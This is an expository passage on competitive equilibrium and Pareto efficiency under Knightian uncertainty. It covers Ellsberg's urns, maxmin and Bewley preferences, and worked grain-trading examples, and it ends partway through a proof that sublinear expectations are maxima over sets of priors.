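# Sublinear prices and Pareto inefficiency in equilibria under Knightian uncertainty

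## What do Knightian uncertainty, competitive equilibrium and Pareto efficiency mean?

General equilibrium theory studies how prices balance the plans of buyers and sellers in all markets at once. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu extended it to uncertainty in the 1950s. In their model, people trade promises whose delivery depends on how the world turns out, such as one amount of grain if the summer is wet and another if it is dry. Prices are linear, meaning that two promises bought together cost the sum of their separate prices. It follows, by a well-known theorem, that once such a market reaches equilibrium, no rearrangement of the goods would make everybody better off.

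A linear price can be read as an expected value under a single probability distribution, but often nobody knows which distribution is right. In *Equilibria under Knightian Price Uncertainty*, Beissner and Riedel (2019) studied competitive markets in which each promise costs its highest expected value across a set of probability distributions. They found that equilibria still exist under weak conditions, but that the resulting allocations are in general inefficient. To explain why, this section covers what it means for probabilities to be unknown, what an equilibrium is, and which step in the usual argument for efficiency depends on linear prices.

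### Risk and uncertainty

The distinction goes back to Frank Knight, a Chicago economist who wanted to explain how firms can earn a profit at all. Under competition and full knowledge, prices fall to the level of costs, leaving no profit. Chance alone does not change this. Riedel (2025), in the lecture slides *Knightian Uncertainty in Economics and Finance*, retells Knight's example of the champagne producer. Nobody can tell in advance which bottles will burst, but over many thousands of bottles the share that bursts is steady. The producer enters the breakage in the books as a fixed cost, and an insurer could also put a price on it. A new business venture cannot be treated this way because it has no long series of similar cases behind it. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, proposed the word "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and kept "uncertainty" for the kind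 that they cannot. He saw profit as the reward for bearing unmeasurable uncertainty, which no insurer will take over.

According to Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, a survey of the field, Knight believed that people facing uncertainty still estimate probabilities and act on them as they would on any others. He thought these estimates lacked an objective basis, such as the symmetry of a die or a long record of frequencies. Relying on historical work by LeRoy and Singell, the survey rejects many later writers' reading of Knight, in which people facing uncertainty have no probabilities in mind. John Maynard Keynes, who also published in 1921, went further than Knight, arguing that somebody setting out for a walk may be unable to call rain more likely than not, less likely than not, or equally likely.

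Economists now speak of Knightian uncertainty, or ambiguity, when the probabilities are not known exactly, a usage closer to Keynes than to Knight. They describe it by a set of priors, 𝒫, which contains every probability distribution over the possible outcomes that is consistent with the available information. The set is convex (if it contains two distributions, it contains every weighted average of them) and compact (closed and bounded), which ensures that a highest and a lowest expected value exist. If 𝒫 has only one member, the situation is one of risk.

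More data can sometimes shrink 𝒫 to a point. A life insurer with many customers, for example, can estimate death rates so well that its remaining ignorance about them hardly matters. Riedel lists circumstances in which this fails, including when parameters change faster than observations accumulate and when processes are so unstable that the law of large numbers does not help.

### Ellsberg's urns

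The standard illustration comes from Daniel Ellsberg. There are two urns, each with 100 balls that are either red or black. Urn I holds 50 of each colour. For Urn II, all anyone knows is that between 30 and 80 of the balls are red. A bet on a colour pays $100 if a ball of that colour is drawn, and nothing otherwise. For Urn II, 𝒫 consists of all distributions that give red a probability p between 0.30 and 0.80 and black a probability 1 − p. (Values of p that aren't whole percentages are averages over several possible compositions of the urn.) In Ellsberg's own version, the share of red in the second urn could be anything from none to all. The narrower range makes the numbers less extreme without changing the argument.

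Consider someone who would rather bet on red from Urn I than on red from Urn II, and who would also rather bet on black from Urn I than on black from Urn II. This is the usual pattern in Ellsberg's problem, and most people see nothing odd in it, since Urn I offers known odds either way. Yet no single probability fits. Suppose the person did attach a probability p to red in Urn II and ranked bets by expected utility. Write u for the utility of money. The bet on red from Urn II is then worth

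u(0) + p · [u(100) − u(0)],

and the same bet on Urn I is worth this expression with ½ in place of p. The first choice implies p < ½. The second implies 1 − p < ½, so p > ½. The shape of u has no bearing on the result, because only two prizes occur, so a dislike of risk cannot explain the choices.

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, concluded that nobody can infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, even roughly, although the behaviour is deliberate and orderly. He gave a second example with a single urn of 90 balls, 30 of them red and the other 60 black or yellow in unknown proportion. People tend to prefer a bet on red to a bet on black. When both bets also pay on yellow, the preference typically flips, although the same change to both bets should not matter. People then prefer "black or yellow", which has a known chance of two thirds, to "red or yellow",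 which could have any chance from one third to one.

Ellsberg offered these as thought experiments, and others soon ran them. According to Machina and Siniscalchi, William Fellner found the preference for known odds among Yale undergraduates in 1961, and later researchers found it among business owners, trade union leaders, actuaries and executives. MacCrimmon and Larsson varied the share of red balls in the three-colour urn from 20 to 50 per cent and saw the most reversals at 33 per cent, almost exactly the share Ellsberg had used. But the effect shrinks considerably when subjects put a money value on each bet separately instead of choosing between two. And when the chance of winning is small, such as one colour out of ten, many subjects prefer the unknown urn, apparently hoping that its true odds are better.

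Howard Raiffa argued that the usual choices are a mistake. He used the three-colour urn, but the argument also works for two urns. If you toss a fair coin to decide which colour to back in Urn II, your chance of winning is ½ · p + ½ · (1 − p) = ½, whatever p is. That makes Urn II as good as Urn I, which would leave no reason to insist on Urn I. Brewer replied in 1963 that this works only if you can choose which side to bet on. That seems a fair point about markets, since a farmer whose crop fails in dry summers cannot toss a coin to decide which weather does the damage.

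According to Ellsberg, Debreu was among those who either did not make the paradoxical choices or said that they would not. The theory of prices here does not depend on who was right. Beissner and Riedel treat 𝒫 as imprecise but objective information that is common knowledge among all participants, just as people know only that Urn II holds between 30 and 80 red balls. Whether people also dislike such imprecision is part of the description of their preferences.

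### Choosing with a set of priors

The best-known description is maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived from axioms in 1989. A person with such preferences computes the expected utility of a plan x under every prior in the set and ranks the plan by the lowest result:

U(x) = min over P in 𝒫 of E_P[u(x)],

where E_P denotes the ordinary expected value under P. Let utility equal money, u(x) = x, and take the bet on red. From Urn I it is worth 50. From Urn II it is worth 100p for the least favourable p, which is 0.30, so 30. The person chooses Urn I. For the bet on black the least favourable prior is p = 0.80, which gives 20, and the person chooses Urn I again. The paradox disappears because different bets bring different priors into play.

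A plan that combines half of each bet on Urn II pays $50 on red and $50 on black. Its value is $50 under every prior, which is more than either bet is worth alone. Gilboa and Schmeidler express this taste for hedging in an axiom, under which any mixture of two equally good plans is at least as good as either. Under another of their axioms, mixing a plan with a constant brings no such benefit, because a constant payoff can't offset variation in the plan's payoffs.

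The set of probabilities in the maxmin formula need not include everything that is logically possible. With the full set, maxmin can look excessively gloomy, because it makes the bet on red worth 30 whether Urn II may hold up to 80 red balls or holds exactly 30. Ellsberg suggested a compromise that averages the expected utility under a best estimate with the worst case. With a best estimate of 55 red balls and equal weights, the bet on red is worth ½ · 55 + ½ · 30 = 42.5 and the bet on black ½ · 45 + ½ · 20 = 32.5, both still below 50. As Machina and Siniscalchi point out, this compromise is maxmin with a smaller set, here the one in which p runs from 0.425 to 0.675.

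Three other kinds of preference will come up later.

*Smooth ambiguity preferences*, due to Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, attach weights to the priors themselves. If M is this second layer of probabilities and φ an increasing function, the value of a plan is

U(x) = E_M[ φ(E_P[u(x)]) ],

and a concave φ expresses aversion to ambiguity. For example, let M put equal weight on 30 and 70 red balls, let u(100) = 1 and u(0) = 0, and let φ be the square root: a bet on either colour from Urn II is then worth about 0.692, against 0.707 for Urn I.

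*Variational preferences*, due to Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini, let every distribution count but add a penalty κ(P) that is larger for less plausible ones:

U(x) = min over all P of ( E_P[u(x)] + κ(P) ).

The smallest penalty is zero. Setting κ to zero on 𝒫 and to infinity elsewhere gives maxmin back.

*Bewley's incomplete preferences* drop the assumption that people can compare every pair of plans. A person strictly prefers x to y only if all priors agree,

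E_P[u(x)] > E_P[u(y)] for every P in 𝒫,

and otherwise keeps whatever he or she already has. A bet on red is worth 50 from Urn I and anything from 30 to 80 from Urn II, so a person with these preferences has no ranking of the two.

### Contingent plans and Arrow–Debreu equilibrium

Suppose several agents trade a single good, grain. Let Ω be the set of possible states of the world, exactly one of which will occur. Here there are two states, a wet year and a dry year. A contingent plan specifies how much grain is delivered in each state. For example, the plan (6, 3) delivers six sacks in a wet year and three in a dry year. Each agent i starts with a contingent plan eᵢ, called the endowment, and ends with a consumption plan cᵢ. The difference cᵢ − eᵢ is the agent's net trade.

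Anna farms on a slope that does well in wet years, and Ben farms in a valley that does better in dry years. Both regard the two states as equally likely, so the example still involves only risk, with one known distribution P = (½, ½). Both have logarithmic utility, so with equal probabilities they rank plans by the product of the quantities in the two states.

| | Wet year | Dry year |
|---|---|---|
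| Anna's endowment | 10 | 1 |
| Ben's endowment | 2 | 5 |
| Total endowment | 12 | 6 |
| Consumption of each in equilibrium | 6 | 3 |
| Anna's net trade | −4 | +2 |
| Ben's net trade | +4 | −2 |

An allocation assigns each agent a consumption plan. It is feasible if the agents' net trades add up to zero or less in every state, so people can throw grain away but cannot create it. If the net trades add up to exactly zero in every state, nothing is left over and the allocation satisfies exact clearing. This difference will matter when prices are sublinear.

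A feasible allocation is Pareto efficient if no other feasible allocation gives every agent a higher utility. Riedel uses this definition, while many textbooks use a stricter one, under which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. The two definitions are equivalent when utilities are continuous and every agent always prefers more grain in any state. In the example, the endowments are inefficient because Anna's product is 10 · 1 = 10 and Ben's is 2 · 5 = 10, whereas giving each of them (6, 3) raises both products to 18. An efficient allocation can be unfair. For example, giving all the grain to Anna is efficient because no other feasible allocation gives her a higher utility.

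Can a market find its way from the endowments to (6, 3)? In the Arrow–Debreu model all trade takes place before anyone knows the state. There is a state price ψ, which gives the price of grain in each state before any weighting by probability. A contingent plan x then has the forward price E_P[ψx], where "forward" means that the parties settle the contract now and deliver later. Each agent may choose any plan c whose net trade costs nothing or less:

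E_P[ψ(c − eᵢ)] ≤ 0.

An Arrow–Debreu equilibrium consists of a state price and a feasible allocation in which every agent's plan is the best that this budget allows.

Suppose ψ = (1, 2), so grain is twice as expensive in a dry year as in a wet one. Anna's budget is ½ · 1 · (c_wet − 10) + ½ · 2 · (c_dry − 1) ≤ 0, which simplifies to c_wet + 2c_dry ≤ 12. She maximizes the product of the two quantities by spending half her wealth on each state, which gives her (6, 3). Ben's endowment is also worth 2 + 2 · 5 = 12, so he chooses the same plan. Together they want 12 sacks in the wet year and 6 in the dry one, which is exactly the total supply. Anna promises Ben four sacks if the year is wet, and he promises her two if it is dry. The price ratio reflects scarcity, since a dry year yields half as much grain in total.

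The budget depends on the probabilities only through the product of probability and state price, which here is ½ · 1 = ½ for the wet year and ½ · 2 = 1 for the dry year. If the market used the distribution (¼, ¾) with the state price (2, 4/3), the two products would be the same and so would every budget. Beissner and Riedel, who credit the observation to Harrison and Kreps, note that general equilibrium theorists therefore usually work with the products directly and leave the distribution out. A single distribution that gives every state a positive probability has no effect of its own on which plans people can afford, but a set of several distributions does, and this effect is the source of sublinear prices.

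In the model, every plan that anyone might want must have a price today. Riedel calls Debreu's version of this requirement "quite heroic". In a more realistic model, which goes back to Roy Radner, people trade financial assets and buy goods as they need them. The allocation is the same if people can reach every contingent plan by trading these assets over time.

### The first welfare theorem

The equilibrium in the example is efficient because, by the first welfare theorem, every Arrow–Debreu equilibrium allocation is Pareto efficient. The proof is by contradiction and takes four steps.

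1. Let ψ and (cᵢ) form an equilibrium, and suppose that some other feasible allocation (dᵢ) gives every agent a higher utility.

2. Agent i chose cᵢ although dᵢ would have been better. Since cᵢ was the best affordable plan, dᵢ must have been too expensive: E_P[ψ(dᵢ − eᵢ)] > 0. This holds for every agent, so the sum of these values over all agents is positive as well.

3. **The linear step.** The expected value under a single P is linear, so the values of the individual trades add up to the value of the total trade:

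   Σᵢ E_P[ψ(dᵢ − eᵢ)] = E_P[ψ Σᵢ(dᵢ − eᵢ)].

   By step 2, the right-hand side is positive.

4. But (dᵢ) is feasible, so Σᵢ(dᵢ − eᵢ) is zero or negative in every state. State prices are never negative, so the right-hand side is zero or negative. This contradicts step 3, and no such allocation exists.

To illustrate the third step, suppose a planner tries to improve on the equilibrium by giving Anna (7, 3) and Ben (5, 3). Anna's net trade is then (−3, +2), which at the equilibrium prices is worth ½ · (−3) + 1 · 2 = +½. Ben's is (+3, −2), worth −½. However the planner divides the 12 and 6 sacks, the two values sum to zero, so they cannot both be positive. At least one person therefore gets a plan that he or she could have bought at the equilibrium prices but did not prefer to (6, 3).

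Step 2 of the proof requires only that no agent strictly prefers another affordable plan to the one they chose. The proof does not assume that agents maximise expected utility, agree on probabilities, or have probabilities at all. It therefore covers maxmin, smooth and variational preferences. It also covers Bewley's incomplete preferences, provided "better off" means strictly preferred under the unanimity rule. As long as prices are linear, ambiguity aversion changes what people buy, but a planner still cannot make everyone better off.

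The argument therefore depends on step 3, which concerns prices, not tastes. *Knight–Walras Equilibria* (2016) puts the uncertainty in the prices instead of the utility functions. When each plan costs its highest expected value over 𝒫, the prior that makes Anna's trade most expensive may differ from the one that makes Ben's most expensive. The values of the separate trades may then add up to more than the value of their total, so the equality in step 3 weakens to an inequality. Both agents can then find the planner's proposal too expensive even though there is enough grain for it.

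## Does ambiguity aversion alone make market outcomes inefficient?

The first welfare theorem implies that market outcomes are efficient even when people are averse to ambiguity, as long as prices are linear, every contingent plan has a price, and people settle their trades once and for all. But ambiguity aversion does affect prices, and therefore how much each person ends up with.

Anna and Ben again have endowments of (10, 1) and (2, 5) sacks and logarithmic utility, but now they know only that the probability of a wet year lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and both have maxmin preferences. The total harvest is twice as large in a wet year, so both end up with more grain in that year. The worst prior for both is therefore the one that makes a wet year least likely, and both act on a probability of 0.4. In equilibrium, a sack promised for a dry year costs three times as much as one promised for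 a wet year, compared with twice as much under equal odds. Anna's endowment is now worth 10 + 3 · 1 = 13 wet-year sacks and Ben's is worth 2 + 3 · 5 = 17. Each spends 40 per cent of that on wet-year grain and the rest on dry-year grain.

| | Wet year | Dry year |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's consumption | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| Ben's consumption | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| Total | 12 | 6 |

When the odds were known and equal, each of them had (6, 3). Now Anna has less grain and Ben has more, because his valley does better in the year they both fear.

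### Subjective beliefs and the test for efficiency

It would be convenient to recognise an efficient allocation without comparing it to every alternative. Rigotti, Shannon and Strzalecki (2008), in *Subjective Beliefs and ex ante Trade*, found a test that works for most models of ambiguity aversion at once. It uses the probabilities that a person's willingness to trade reveals. An agent's subjective beliefs at a plan c are

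π(c) = { Q : E_Q[y] ≥ E_Q[c] for every plan y with U(y) ≥ U(c) }.

Q belongs to the set if every plan the agent likes at least as well as c has at least as high an expected value under Q as c does. An agent who holds c will turn down every trade offered at the odds Q.

For an expected-utility agent with prior P and smooth utility there is only one such Q, and it is proportional to P(ω) · u′(c(ω)), the probability of each state times the marginal utility of grain there. At the plan (6, 3) with equal odds, Anna's marginal utilities are 1/6 and 1/3, so her subjective belief is (1/3, 2/3). The 2/3 combines the probability she gives a dry year, which is one half, with how badly she would need grain in one. Subjective beliefs coincide with probabilities in the usual sense only at a constant plan, where marginal utility is the same in every state.

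The theorem of Rigotti and colleagues concerns interior allocations, in which everyone consumes something in every state, and assumes that preferences are convex and that people always want more. Such an allocation, with nothing left over, is Pareto efficient exactly when some Q belongs to every agent's set:

π₁(c₁) ∩ π₂(c₂) ∩ … ∩ π_I(c_I) ≠ ∅.

One direction repeats the argument for the first welfare theorem, with the shared belief Q in place of market prices. An agent who strictly prefers dᵢ to cᵢ would still find dᵢ at least as good as cᵢ after giving up a tiny fraction of dᵢ, so dᵢ has a strictly higher expected value under Q. This cannot hold for every agent, because the cᵢ already add up to the total endowment. The other direction is the second welfare theorem. If preferences are convex, every efficient interior allocation has linear prices at which no agent can get a preferred plan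 without spending more. Scaled to add up to one, these prices are a probability distribution that belongs to every agent's set.

In the example with unknown odds, Anna's plan (5.2, 2.6) gives weights of 0.4/5.2 and 0.6/2.6, a ratio of 1 to 3. Ben's plan (6.8, 3.4) gives the same ratio, so both have the subjective belief (1/4, 3/4) and the allocation passes the test. The endowments fail it by a wide margin, because Anna's subjective belief in a wet year is 1/16 at (10, 1) and Ben's is about 0.79 at (2, 5). Ben's is high partly because a wet year is his bad state, so his worst prior gives it a probability of 0.6.

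### Beliefs at certainty

At a constant plan, a maxmin agent's set of subjective beliefs is the whole set of priors. All priors give a constant plan the same value, and any small departure from it brings into play whichever prior is least favourable to that departure. Here are the subjective probabilities of red for people who hold a constant plan and think about Ellsberg's second urn, with between 30 and 80 red balls out of 100:

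| Preferences | Subjective probability of red at a constant plan |
|---|---|
| Expected utility with prior 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Maxmin with all priors from 0.30 to 0.80 | anything from 0.30 to 0.80 |
| Smooth, with equal weights on 0.30 and 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Variational | every probability with penalty κ = 0 |

The smooth agent has a single belief because, close to certainty, all the expected utilities are nearly equal and the curvature of φ hardly matters. This agent dislikes ambiguity but will take a small enough share of any bet that is favourable on average.

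None of the entries depends on how much the person consumes. Rigotti and colleagues ensure this with a condition they call translation invariance at certainty. If a person with a constant plan would accept some positive multiple of a net trade, such as "one more sack in a wet year, one and a half fewer in a dry year", then they must also accept some positive multiple of it, perhaps a much smaller one, at every other constant plan. According to Beissner and Riedel, expected utility and the maxmin, smooth and variational models all satisfy this condition.

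State-dependent needs can violate it. Suppose somebody's utility is ½ ln c_wet + ½ √c_dry. At a constant plan of one sack, the ratio of marginal utilities is 2 to 1, so the subjective belief in a wet year is 2/3. At four sacks, the ratio is 1 to 1 and the belief is 1/2, so this person has no single belief at certainty. The trade h above is acceptable in small amounts at the first plan, but not in any amount at the second.

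### Full insurance when the total is certain

The test is especially simple when the total endowment is the same in every state, although individual endowments vary (no aggregate uncertainty). People who share a prior should then insure each other completely. According to Ghirardato and Siniscalchi (2018), in *Risk Sharing in the Small and in the Large*, Billot, Chateauneuf, Gilboa and Tallon proved this in 2000 for risk-averse agents with maxmin preferences. Chateauneuf, Dana and Tallon proved a similar result that year for Choquet expected utility, a related model in which the weights on events need not add up as probabilities do.

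The reason fits in a few lines. Let P belong to every agent's set of priors and give every state a positive probability. Replace each plan cᵢ by the constant amount E_P[cᵢ]. These amounts add up to the expected total, which is just the total, so the new allocation is feasible. For any agent whose plan varied,

Uᵢ(cᵢ) ≤ E_P[uᵢ(cᵢ)] < uᵢ(E_P[cᵢ]).

The first step holds because the worst case over a set is never better than the case given by any one member of the set. The second holds because a risk-averse person prefers getting the mean of a varying plan for certain to the plan itself. Everyone whose plan varied gains and nobody loses, so an efficient allocation must give everybody a constant plan. Conversely, every interior allocation of constant plans is efficient, because P lies in everybody's set of subjective beliefs.

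If the agents have no prior in common, they bet. Suppose Anna puts the probability of red at no more than 0.45 and Ben at no less than 0.55, and both have constant plans. Anna promises Ben one unit if the ball is red, and he promises her one if it is black. Under her worst prior, Anna expects to gain 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 units, and so does Ben under his. If the stakes are small enough, both are better off. Rigotti and colleagues extended this equivalence between full insurance and shared beliefs well beyond maxmin, to strictly convex preferences, under which people like to smooth consumption across states.

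Ghirardato and Siniscalchi showed that even convexity isn't necessary. They cite evidence of investors who seek risk and insurance customers who seek ambiguity, as well as L'Haridon and Placido's observation of subjects whose choices look ambiguity-averse but contradict the usual axiom about hedging. Their condition mainly restricts people who already have a constant plan. Where the indifference curve is smooth, such a person must strictly prefer that plan to every other plan with the same expected value, calculated with the probabilities implied by the slope of the curve. In one of their examples, two agents start from uncertain endowments where their preferences aren't convex, and one of them would accept a more volatile plan. Yet the only efficient allocations insure both agents fully, and a market with linear prices can still reach full insurance despite this local taste for volatility.

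Beissner and Riedel compare linear with sublinear prices in a small economy of this kind. There are two states and two agents, Carla with endowment (1/3, 2/3) and David with (2/3, 1/3), so the total is 1 in both states. Under linear prices, if both states have probability ½, claims to the two states cost the same. Each endowment is then worth as much as half a unit in each state, and each agent consumes (½, ½).

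Now let the probability p of state 1 lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and let both agents have maxmin preferences. They still insure fully, but many prices support this outcome. At linear prices proportional to (p, 1 − p), for any p in this range, neither agent wants to deviate from consuming the same amount in both states. Carla's endowment then buys her (2 − p)/3 units in each state and David's buys him (1 + p)/3, so her consumption ranges from 0.467 to 0.533 depending on the prices. All these equilibria are efficient and differ only in how the agents share the gains from insurance. Those gains are larger than before. With logarithmic utility, Carla would give up her uninsured endowment for as little as 0.471 certain units if the odds were known to be equal, and for as little as 0.440 under maxmin.

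### Equilibrium with Bewley's preferences

In *Uncertainty and Risk in Financial Markets* (2005), Luca Rigotti and Chris Shannon model an Arrow–Debreu market in which people have Bewley's incomplete preferences, so they rank one plan above another only if it is better under all their priors. Dana and Riedel extended the analysis to many periods in *Intertemporal Equilibria with Knightian Uncertainty* (2012). With these preferences, an equilibrium requires only that nobody can afford a plan they rank above their own.

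We can find these equilibria by picking one prior from each agent's set, not necessarily the same one for everybody, and computing the Arrow–Debreu equilibrium among expected-utility agents with those priors. The result is also an equilibrium with Bewley's preferences. If Carla chose the best affordable plan under her selected prior, then any plan that is better under all her priors is better under that one too, so she cannot afford it. Dana and Riedel also proved that every interior equilibrium arises in this way. The larger the sets of priors, the more equilibria there are. *Pareto Optimality and Indeterminancy of General Equilibrium under Knightian Uncertainty* establishes a similar equivalence that also covers incomplete markets.

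The example of Carla and David shows how many equilibria there can be. Suppose both have logarithmic utility and a set of priors that gives state 1 every probability from 0.4 to 0.6, and claims to the two states have the same price. If Carla uses the prior x for state 1 and David uses 1 − x, Carla chooses (x, 1 − x) and David chooses (1 − x, x). Their choices add up to 1 in each state, so this is an equilibrium for every x from 0.4 to 0.6, and there are more equilibria at other prices. At x = 0.4, Carla has traded only a little, from (1/3, 2/3) to (0.4, 0.6). At x = 0.6, she has traded past full insurance and now has more in the state where she used to have less.

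All of these equilibria are efficient, though efficiency is a weaker requirement here than elsewhere. An outcome is inefficient only if a planner could find a change that improves every agent's expected utility under every one of that agent's priors, and such a change is harder to find when there are more priors. If the priors ranged from 1/3 to 2/3, the endowments themselves would be an equilibrium, and Carla and David could go without insurance and the outcome would still be efficient in this sense.

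Some of these equilibria are also hard to believe, because they require people to accept plans they cannot rank against what they already had. Under Bewley's principle of inertia, people give up their endowment only for a plan they prefer to it. (Rigotti and Shannon let weak preference suffice, while Dana and Riedel require strict preference.) In the example, inertia excludes full insurance. Under the prior 0.4, Carla's endowment is as good as 0.505 units for certain, so she will not accept half a unit. The same is true of David under the prior 0.6, and there is not enough to give both of them more than 0.505. Of the equilibria at equal prices, those with x from 0.4 to about 0.469 remain. Full insurance would just become acceptable if the range of priors were narrowed to about 0.415 to 0.585.

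Equilibria with inertia always exist under Dana and Riedel's assumptions. They give each agent a complete preference that ranks plans by the smallest gain over the endowment,

V(x) = min over P in 𝒫 of E_P[u(x) − u(e)],

and find an equilibrium for these agents. The endowment itself has value zero, so nobody moves to a plan that is worse under any prior.

Their main example has a similar threshold. Two agents have incomes that add up to a constant in every period, and each income depends on two random walks. Everyone knows that the steps of the first walk are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The steps of the second have the same variance, but everyone knows only that their mean lies between −κ and κ. Both agents have constant absolute risk aversion of 1, so they would give up expected income equal to half the variance in exchange for certainty. The two walks together add a variance of 2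 per period, so certainty is worth one unit per period. If κ is at most 1, no prior has a high enough mean to outweigh this, and full insurance is an equilibrium with inertia. If κ is above 1, each agent has a prior under which keeping the income is better. There is then an equilibrium in which they insure each other completely against the first walk and not at all against the second.

Inertia narrows the range of equilibria but leaves a continuum of them on either side of the threshold. The interest rate, for instance, remains indeterminate. Before imposing inertia, Dana and Riedel find equilibria with every rate of the form ρ + α²/2, where ρ is the agents' rate of impatience and α lies between −κ and κ. Still, Rigotti and Shannon found that prices and allocations vary continuously with the underlying data, so a small amount of uncertainty changes an equilibrium only slightly. In Carla and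 David's case, the range for x shrinks to ½ as the priors approach ½.

Efficiency is less certain if markets reopen. In *Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium under Knightian Uncertainty*, Beissner and Zierhut (2019) let people with Bewley's preferences trade long-lived assets on several dates and revise their priors in between. With a single prior, Bayes' law determines the revision. With several, people may update every prior or discard some of them. Under the maximum-likelihood rule, they keep only the priors that gave the observed event the highest probability. Someone who discards priors may abandon their original plan, and the first welfare theorem then no longer applies, because its proof compares plans that people carry out. Beissner and Zierhut construct an economy in which all equilibria are inefficient for this reason, even though trading in its assets can deliver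 any contingent plan. If everybody updates all priors by Bayes' law, equilibria are efficient again. But news may then make people unsure about probabilities they knew before, and no updating rule consistent with Bayes' law always avoids both problems.

### Sharing ambiguity when the total varies

Harvests and national incomes do vary, so people have to share uncertainty that insurance cannot remove. Much of the indeterminacy then disappears. The many equilibrium prices in the maxmin version of Carla and David's economy come from the kink at constant plans, where the agents have many subjective beliefs. If the total varies, somebody's consumption must vary too, and, as Mandler (2013) explains, that person typically has only one worst-case distribution at plans close to their own. One such person is enough to pin down equilibrium prices in most exchange economies, but Mandler also found that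 the indeterminacy can persist when people can invest in production.

A shared prior no longer ensures that people pool their risks as they would under expected utility. Suppose Anna and Ben again have a total of (12, 6), but only Anna is ambiguity-averse, with maxmin preferences and all priors from 0.2 to 0.8 for a wet year. Ben maximises expected utility with a prior of ½, which is also one of Anna's priors. In equilibrium, dry-year grain costs about 3.13 times as much as wet-year grain. Anna consumes 3.18 sacks in either year, while Ben consumes 8.82 in a wet year and 2.82 in a dry one, so he bears the whole six-sack difference between the years. If Anna had also acted on the prior ½, both would have consumed twice as much in the wet year as in the dry one. The equilibrium division is still efficient, because Ben's subjective belief in a wet year at this allocation, about 0.24, is also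 one of Anna's.

Anna would choose a constant plan at any price ratio between 1/4 and 4, whereas an expected-utility agent does so at exactly one ratio. Bossaerts, Ghirardato and colleagues (2010), in *Ambiguity in asset markets*, combine theory and experiments to study such behaviour in financial markets. They argue that people differ in their aversion to ambiguity as they do in their aversion to risk, but with different effects. A very risk-averse investor still holds a small amount of a risky position that pays well enough on average, whereas a sufficiently ambiguity-averse investor refuses to hold an ambiguous portfolio over a range of prices, so less averse investors must hold all of it. Researchers can therefore use portfolio holdings to distinguish the two attitudes when prices alone might not be enough.

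When probabilities are known and agents are risk-averse, efficient allocations are comonotone, meaning everybody's consumption rises and falls together. *Efficiency in Pure-Exchange Economies with Risk-Averse Monetary Utilities* (Ghossoub and Zhu, 2024) extends this result to a broad class of cautious preferences that includes the negatives of many risk measures used in finance. It also proves that when doubling a plan doubles its value, competitive equilibria exist and both welfare theorems hold. These preferences can take the form of a worst case over many distributions, but they depend only on how a plan's payoffs are distributed under one reference probability, so they describe caution about risk more than ignorance of the odds.

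Hara, Mukerji and colleagues (2026) found in *Sharing Model Uncertainty* that comonotonicity can fail when the odds themselves are ambiguous and agents have smooth ambiguity preferences. They assume that people learn afterwards which probability model was in force. In their leading example, the economy is in a boom or a bust, and a committee eventually announces which. Total income is high with probability ¾ in a boom and ¼ in a bust, and is otherwise low. Contracts can therefore depend on the regime as well as on income.

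Efficient sharing then requires that, in each state ω, the product

λᵢ · φᵢ′(E_P[uᵢ(cᵢ)]) · uᵢ′(cᵢ(ω))

be the same for every agent i, where P is the model in force and λᵢ is a fixed weight that reflects the agent's wealth. The middle factor is new compared with expected utility. For an ambiguity-averse agent it is larger in the regime with lower expected utility, so this agent gets a larger share in a bust. Suppose that total income is 12 or 6, both agents have logarithmic utility, one is ambiguity-neutral and the other has φ(v) = −e^(−v). With weights that split income equally in a boom, the averse agent gets about 56 per cent of it in a bust. The neutral agent thus receives 6 out of 12 in a boom but only 5.3 out of 12 in a bust. If high income were slightly larger in a bust than in a boom, this agent would consume less in a state where there is more to go round. That would look like a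 failure of risk sharing to an observer who sees only incomes and consumption, although it is the efficient arrangement.

When the total is unambiguous, Hara and colleagues recover the sharing rules of expected utility. The rules differ only when the total is ambiguous and some people are more averse to ambiguity than others. These differences also affect asset prices. Even if each person's relative ambiguity aversion is constant, the economy as a whole behaves like a single consumer who is more ambiguity-averse in busts than in booms, because the most averse people hold a larger share of the total in bad times. In a version with normally distributed growth, the reward that investors demand per unit of risk rises in bad times and fluctuates more than standard models allow. Both patterns are prominent in the data, and here they arise with an efficient allocation.

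## How does a set of probabilities produce sublinear prices?

Beissner and Riedel replace the expected value in the budget constraint with the highest expected value over 𝒫 and leave the rest of the Arrow–Debreu model unchanged.

For Ellsberg's Urn II, with its 30 to 80 red balls, a $100 bet on red then costs $80 and a $100 bet on black costs $70. Buying the two bets separately costs $150, but a single contract that pays $100 on either colour costs $100, because its expected value is $100 under every prior.

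### The axioms and what they imply

Beissner and Riedel define this way of valuing plans by five properties. A function 𝔼 that assigns a number to every contingent plan is a sublinear expectation if, for all plans x and y:

1. it preserves constants: 𝔼[m] = m for every number m;
2. it is monotone: if x ≤ y in every state, then 𝔼[x] ≤ 𝔼[y];
3. it is subadditive: 𝔼[x + y] ≤ 𝔼[x] + 𝔼[y];
4. it is positively homogeneous: 𝔼[λx] = λ𝔼[x] for every λ > 0;
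5. it is relevant: 𝔼[−x] < 0 for every x that is nowhere negative and not zero everywhere.

An ordinary expected value has the first four properties, with equality in the third, and it has the fifth if every state has a positive probability. The fourth covers only positive multiples, so buying twice as much costs twice as much, but the selling price can differ from the buying price. The fifth means that anyone who gives up something of value in at least one state gets paid for it.

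None of these properties mentions a set of probabilities, yet together they imply one. For every such 𝔼 there is exactly one convex and compact set 𝒫 with

𝔼[x] = max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[x] for every plan x,

and every prior in 𝒫 gives every state a positive probability. Statisticians, decision theorists and researchers on financial risk have all used versions of this result, and Beissner and Riedel cite it without proof. With finitely many states, the proof is short.

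Fix a plan x and consider all pairs (y, t) of a plan y and a number t ≥ 𝔼[y]. By subadditivity and homogeneity, these pairs form a convex cone. The pair (x, 𝔼[x]) lies on its boundary, so some hyperplane touches the cone there and has the whole cone on one side. The hyperplane cannot be vertical, because 𝔼 is finite for every plan, and it passes through the origin, because the cone contains the whole ray through (x, 𝔼[x]). It is therefore the graph of a linear function ℓ with

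ℓ(y) ≤ 𝔼[y] for every plan y, and ℓ(x) = 𝔼[x].

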